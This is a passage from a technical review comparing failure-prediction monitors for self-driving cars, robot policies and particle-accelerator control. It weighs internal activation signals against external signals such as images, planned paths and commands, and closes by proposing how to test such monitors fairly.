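| Failure | Activations | Motion, instruction and planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path more than 1 m too far to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
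| Path touches the road's edge where the human's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Advani and colleagues tested adding the activations to the monitor's inputs in four cases and found no statistically clear improvement in any of them. Scores were slightly lower in three of the cases. An ideal monitor could ignore useless inputs, so these lower scores probably reflect chance or the difficulty of learning from more inputs with limited data.

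The first three definitions favour the outside monitor, since they compare the planned path with the human's path and the monitor received the planned path. The last two are fairer because they depend on other road users and the road's edges, which the monitor had no direct information about. The monitor still did about as well as the activations or better.

The planned path was essential, however. For a broader definition of failure that also included collisions, the activations had an AUROC of 0.844. The car's motion and the instruction reached 0.753, the planned path and the instruction reached 0.815, and motion, path and instruction together reached 0.900. Without the planned path, the comparison would have suggested that internal signals were better. The result therefore supports monitoring commands together with the observable state.

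A monitor can also score highly by recognizing difficult situations. The driving instruction alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because most of these errors occur in turns. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance.

Advani and colleagues found the same pattern with LaneSegNet, a network that maps road lanes from camera images. Monitors predicted large mapping errors with an AUROC of 0.780 from the network's activations, 0.825 from its output, and 0.811 from both together. Neither experiment measured lead time, since the networks processed recordings and never controlled a car. The monitors were small networks, so a more capable one might extract more information from the activations.

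### Camera images or network internals

Research on live simulated driving began with a monitor that uses only the camera. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network called SelfOracle to compress and reconstruct images from normal driving. A large reconstruction error means the current image is unfamiliar. SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and off-road episodes, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. But the researchers caused the failures by adding darkness, rain or snow, and warn that a gradual change in conditions may make the lead time look longer.

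*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses the driving network itself to calculate an attention map for every image, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the steering command. The monitor raises an alarm when these maps look unusual or change sharply from one image to the next.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares both monitors with an ensemble of several copies of the driving network, each trained from different random starting weights. The ensemble's warning score is the disagreement between the copies' steering angles.

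Both comparisons use the F₃ score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives much more weight to recall:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P + R}$$

A monitor that catches every failure scores 77% even if three quarters of its alarms are false. The table's 2022 figures come from Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, and its 2024 figures come from Grewal and colleagues. Both sets of figures are averages of the results for one, two and three seconds before failure.

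| Cause of failure | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 | ThirdEye, 2024 | Ensemble of ten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 33% | 80% | 92% | 66% | 87% |
| Milder weather | 69% | 80% | 76% | 47% | 93% |
| Faulty driving network | 69% | 96% | 57% | 84% | 95% |
| Average | 57% | 85% | 75% | 66% | 92% |

The overall ranking of SelfOracle and ThirdEye reversed between the two studies, although the test drives came from the same collection. In 2022, both monitors had thresholds intended to give false alarms in 5% of normal cases. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues used the threshold that worked best for each monitor, which was stricter for SelfOracle, and changed how they divided the recordings into seconds. SelfOracle's 2022 average is also lower than the roughly 70% implied by its published precision and recall, though the averaging method may explain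 the gap.

ThirdEye did better than SelfOracle on faulty networks in both studies, which fits the exception for a network that changes. These drives had normal weather, so the images at first resembled SelfOracle's training data, while ThirdEye used the faulty network's own attention maps.

The ensemble did even better on these failures, but it may not have been an internal monitor. Grewal and colleagues trained the ensemble's networks to drive well and appear to have run them on recorded images from the faulty networks' drives. If so, the ensemble had no access to the network that was failing, and the images alone were enough to predict most of the failures.

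A simpler uncertainty measure, how much the steering varies when parts of one network are randomly switched off, scored 73% to 76% on average, about the same as SelfOracle. None of these comparisons includes a monitor trained on the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading and its recent steering, though that would be an obvious baseline for predicting when a car will leave the road.

### Image features outside and inside a robot policy

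Researchers have found useful signals both inside and outside VLAs. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) cites SAFE as evidence for internal signals and FPC-VLA, in which a separate vision-language model supervises the robot, as evidence for external ones. It also examines whether the internal signals can be split into individual, interpretable features. Such features might help engineers find the cause of a failure, which would be a reason to use internal signals even if they predicted failures no better than external ones.

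For many controllers, one advantage of an outside monitor is that it can use newer information than the policy. A VLA may plan 50 actions and carry them all out before it processes another image. If an object slips after the tenth action, the policy's activations cannot reflect the slip until the policy plans again.

Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *VLA-Corrector*, built a monitor for this gap. At every step, a small network predicts how the features of the camera image should change after the current action. The monitor then compares the predicted change Δ*Z*ₑₓₚ with the actual change Δ*Z*ᵣₑₐₗ:

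$$E = 1 - \frac{\Delta Z_{\text{exp}} \cdot \Delta Z_{\text{real}}}{\lVert \Delta Z_{\text{exp}} \rVert \, \lVert \Delta Z_{\text{real}} \rVert}$$

*E* is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. When *E* stays unusually high for five steps, the robot discards the rest of its plan and makes a new one. The monitor therefore reacts after an error has begun, but possibly before the policy receives another image.

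The π0.5 policy completed 64.35% of simulated tasks in the MetaWorld benchmark with this external monitor, 49.55% when the monitor was part of the policy, and 48.70% without a monitor. For several reasons, the experiment does not show that external features detect failures better than the policy's internals do.

The percentages are task success rates, not detection rates. The "external" monitor also took its features from the policy's image encoder, whose weights Pan and colleagues left unchanged. They trained the internal monitor, which used the policy's last layer, together with the policy. They suggest this joint training may have interfered with the policy's ability to choose actions, so the internal version's low success rate may reflect worse actions rather than worse warnings. A clean comparison would require training both monitors on the same fixed policy.

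The size of the difference is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the external monitor's success rate is 58.7% for what appears to be the same policy, benchmark and plan length.

The monitor by Song and colleagues is more strictly external because it does its own image processing. When it raised an alarm, their system added a recovery instruction to the policy's prompt. Over five test conditions, this increased the average success rate from 81.1% to 86.9%, close to the 88.1% achieved by a rule with access to the objects' exact positions. A monitor can therefore be useful without internal signals, but Song and colleagues did not test whether adding activations would have improved theirs.

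### A simple baseline from positions and commands

PushT is a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table with a round tool. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) compares several monitors on recordings of this task. The monitors received only the tool's position and the target positions sent to it, in 3.2-second windows. To create abnormal cases, Barak Or altered either the positions or the targets, for example by delaying part of the motion or reversing the order of several targets.

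The simplest monitor uses five small networks to predict the tool's next position from its current position and target. Its score for each window is the largest difference between the networks' average prediction and the recorded position.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.982 |
| Prediction error, scaled by the networks' disagreement | 0.972 |
| Maximum of the scaled error and two measures of abrupt change | 0.957 |
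| Disagreement between the networks alone | 0.828 |
| Abrupt changes in position alone | 0.592 |

Combining scores gave worse results than using prediction error alone. Taking the maximum of the scores can misrank windows that the prediction score ranks correctly. Suppose, for example, that a normal window has a prediction score of 0.5 and an abruptness score of 0.9, while an altered window has scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The prediction score is correctly higher for the altered window, but the maximum is higher for the normal one, at 0.9 compared with 0.8.

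The position-only score did poorly partly because two of the six types of alteration changed only the targets. Its average precision, a version of the AUPRC, was 0.901, but chance would give about 0.88 because 88.2% of the windows were altered.

The test strongly favours prediction error, because each alteration creates a mismatch between positions and targets. The altered windows were also not real failures. The monitors had no access to a policy's activations, so the study does not compare internal and external signals. It does show that a simple model of how positions follow commands belongs among the baselines.

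### Switching controllers when observations look unfamiliar

Monitoring the observations can also determine which controller to use. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid RL-ES Control in Time-Varying Systems* describes this for controlling the beam shape in a particle accelerator. A policy trained with reinforcement learning works quickly under familiar conditions. When the beam looks unfamiliar, the system switches to extremum seeking, which tries small changes to the settings and follows those that improve the result, without a model of the machine.

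To judge familiarity, a separate network compresses each beam profile into a latent vector *z*. The monitor then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the average μ of familiar profiles:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how familiar profiles vary. A deviation of 2 counts as a distance of 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and a distance of 4 where it is 0.5. The latent vector comes from the monitor, not the policy, so the same switch could protect any controller.

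In the test, magnet movements produced beam profiles that were absent from the policy's training data. A plot of the latent vectors separated this case from familiar operation, but the plot does not show how early the switch would happen or how often it would interrupt a policy that was performing well. Unfamiliar observations do not always lead to failure, as Xu and colleagues' tests with the green towel showed.

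### A fair test

A fair test needs one fixed controller and a set of successful and failed runs. For each run, researchers would record the sensor readings, images, commands, plans and activations, so that every monitor could process the same runs.

The main baseline should be a network trained on the recent history of sensor readings and commands, along with any images or plans the policy uses. It should get the same failure examples and as much tuning as the internal monitor. The central comparison is between this baseline and a version that also receives the policy's activations, as Advani and colleagues recommend. Researchers could also replace the activations with those from an unrelated run. If the improvement over the baseline remains, it does not come from the policy's response to the current situation.

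Testing both monitors on the same episodes makes small differences easier to interpret. Suppose the baseline catches 80 of 100 failures and the version with activations catches 88. If the version with activations catches ten failures that the baseline misses and misses two that the baseline catches, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If those numbers are 14 and 6, the totals are the same but the probability is about 12%.

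A comparison should set all monitors to the same false-alarm rate. In simulated driving, *EvoEye* (2026) sets SelfOracle and simpler monitors, such as one based on time to collision, to raise false alarms on 1% or 5% of frames in safe drives. For a robot that stops at every alarm, a rate per run would be better than a rate per frame, since false alarms come in bursts.

A single threshold may suit one monitor better than another, so researchers should repeat the comparison at several false-alarm rates. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) introduces a score, AUCPDT, that summarizes the tradeoff between accuracy and early detection without fixing a threshold. The score is useful for comparing methods, but operators also need to know how a monitor performs at the false-alarm rate they can accept for their robot.

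Researchers should include types of failure in the tests that were absent from training. For a drone, they could train the monitors on damaged propellers and weak motors, test them on delayed sensors, then repeat this with each of the other types held out. They should also compare successful and failed runs of the same manoeuvre, so that a monitor cannot score well just by detecting a sharp turn.

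Researchers should measure lead time from the warning to the last moment when the robot could still recover. They can find that moment by restarting failed runs, as in *RESCUE*, with the backup response the real robot would use. The main result should be the share of all failures, including missed ones, in which the warning came before that moment.

Repeating the test with 10, 30, 100 and 300 failures in the training set would help explain any advantage that activations have over the baseline. If activations help only when there are few examples, the policy has probably computed a useful feature that the baseline could learn with more data. If they still help when there are many examples, they may contain information that the baseline lacks, and researchers could check whether it comes from a sensor missing from the baseline's inputs, a longer history or a random choice inside the policy.
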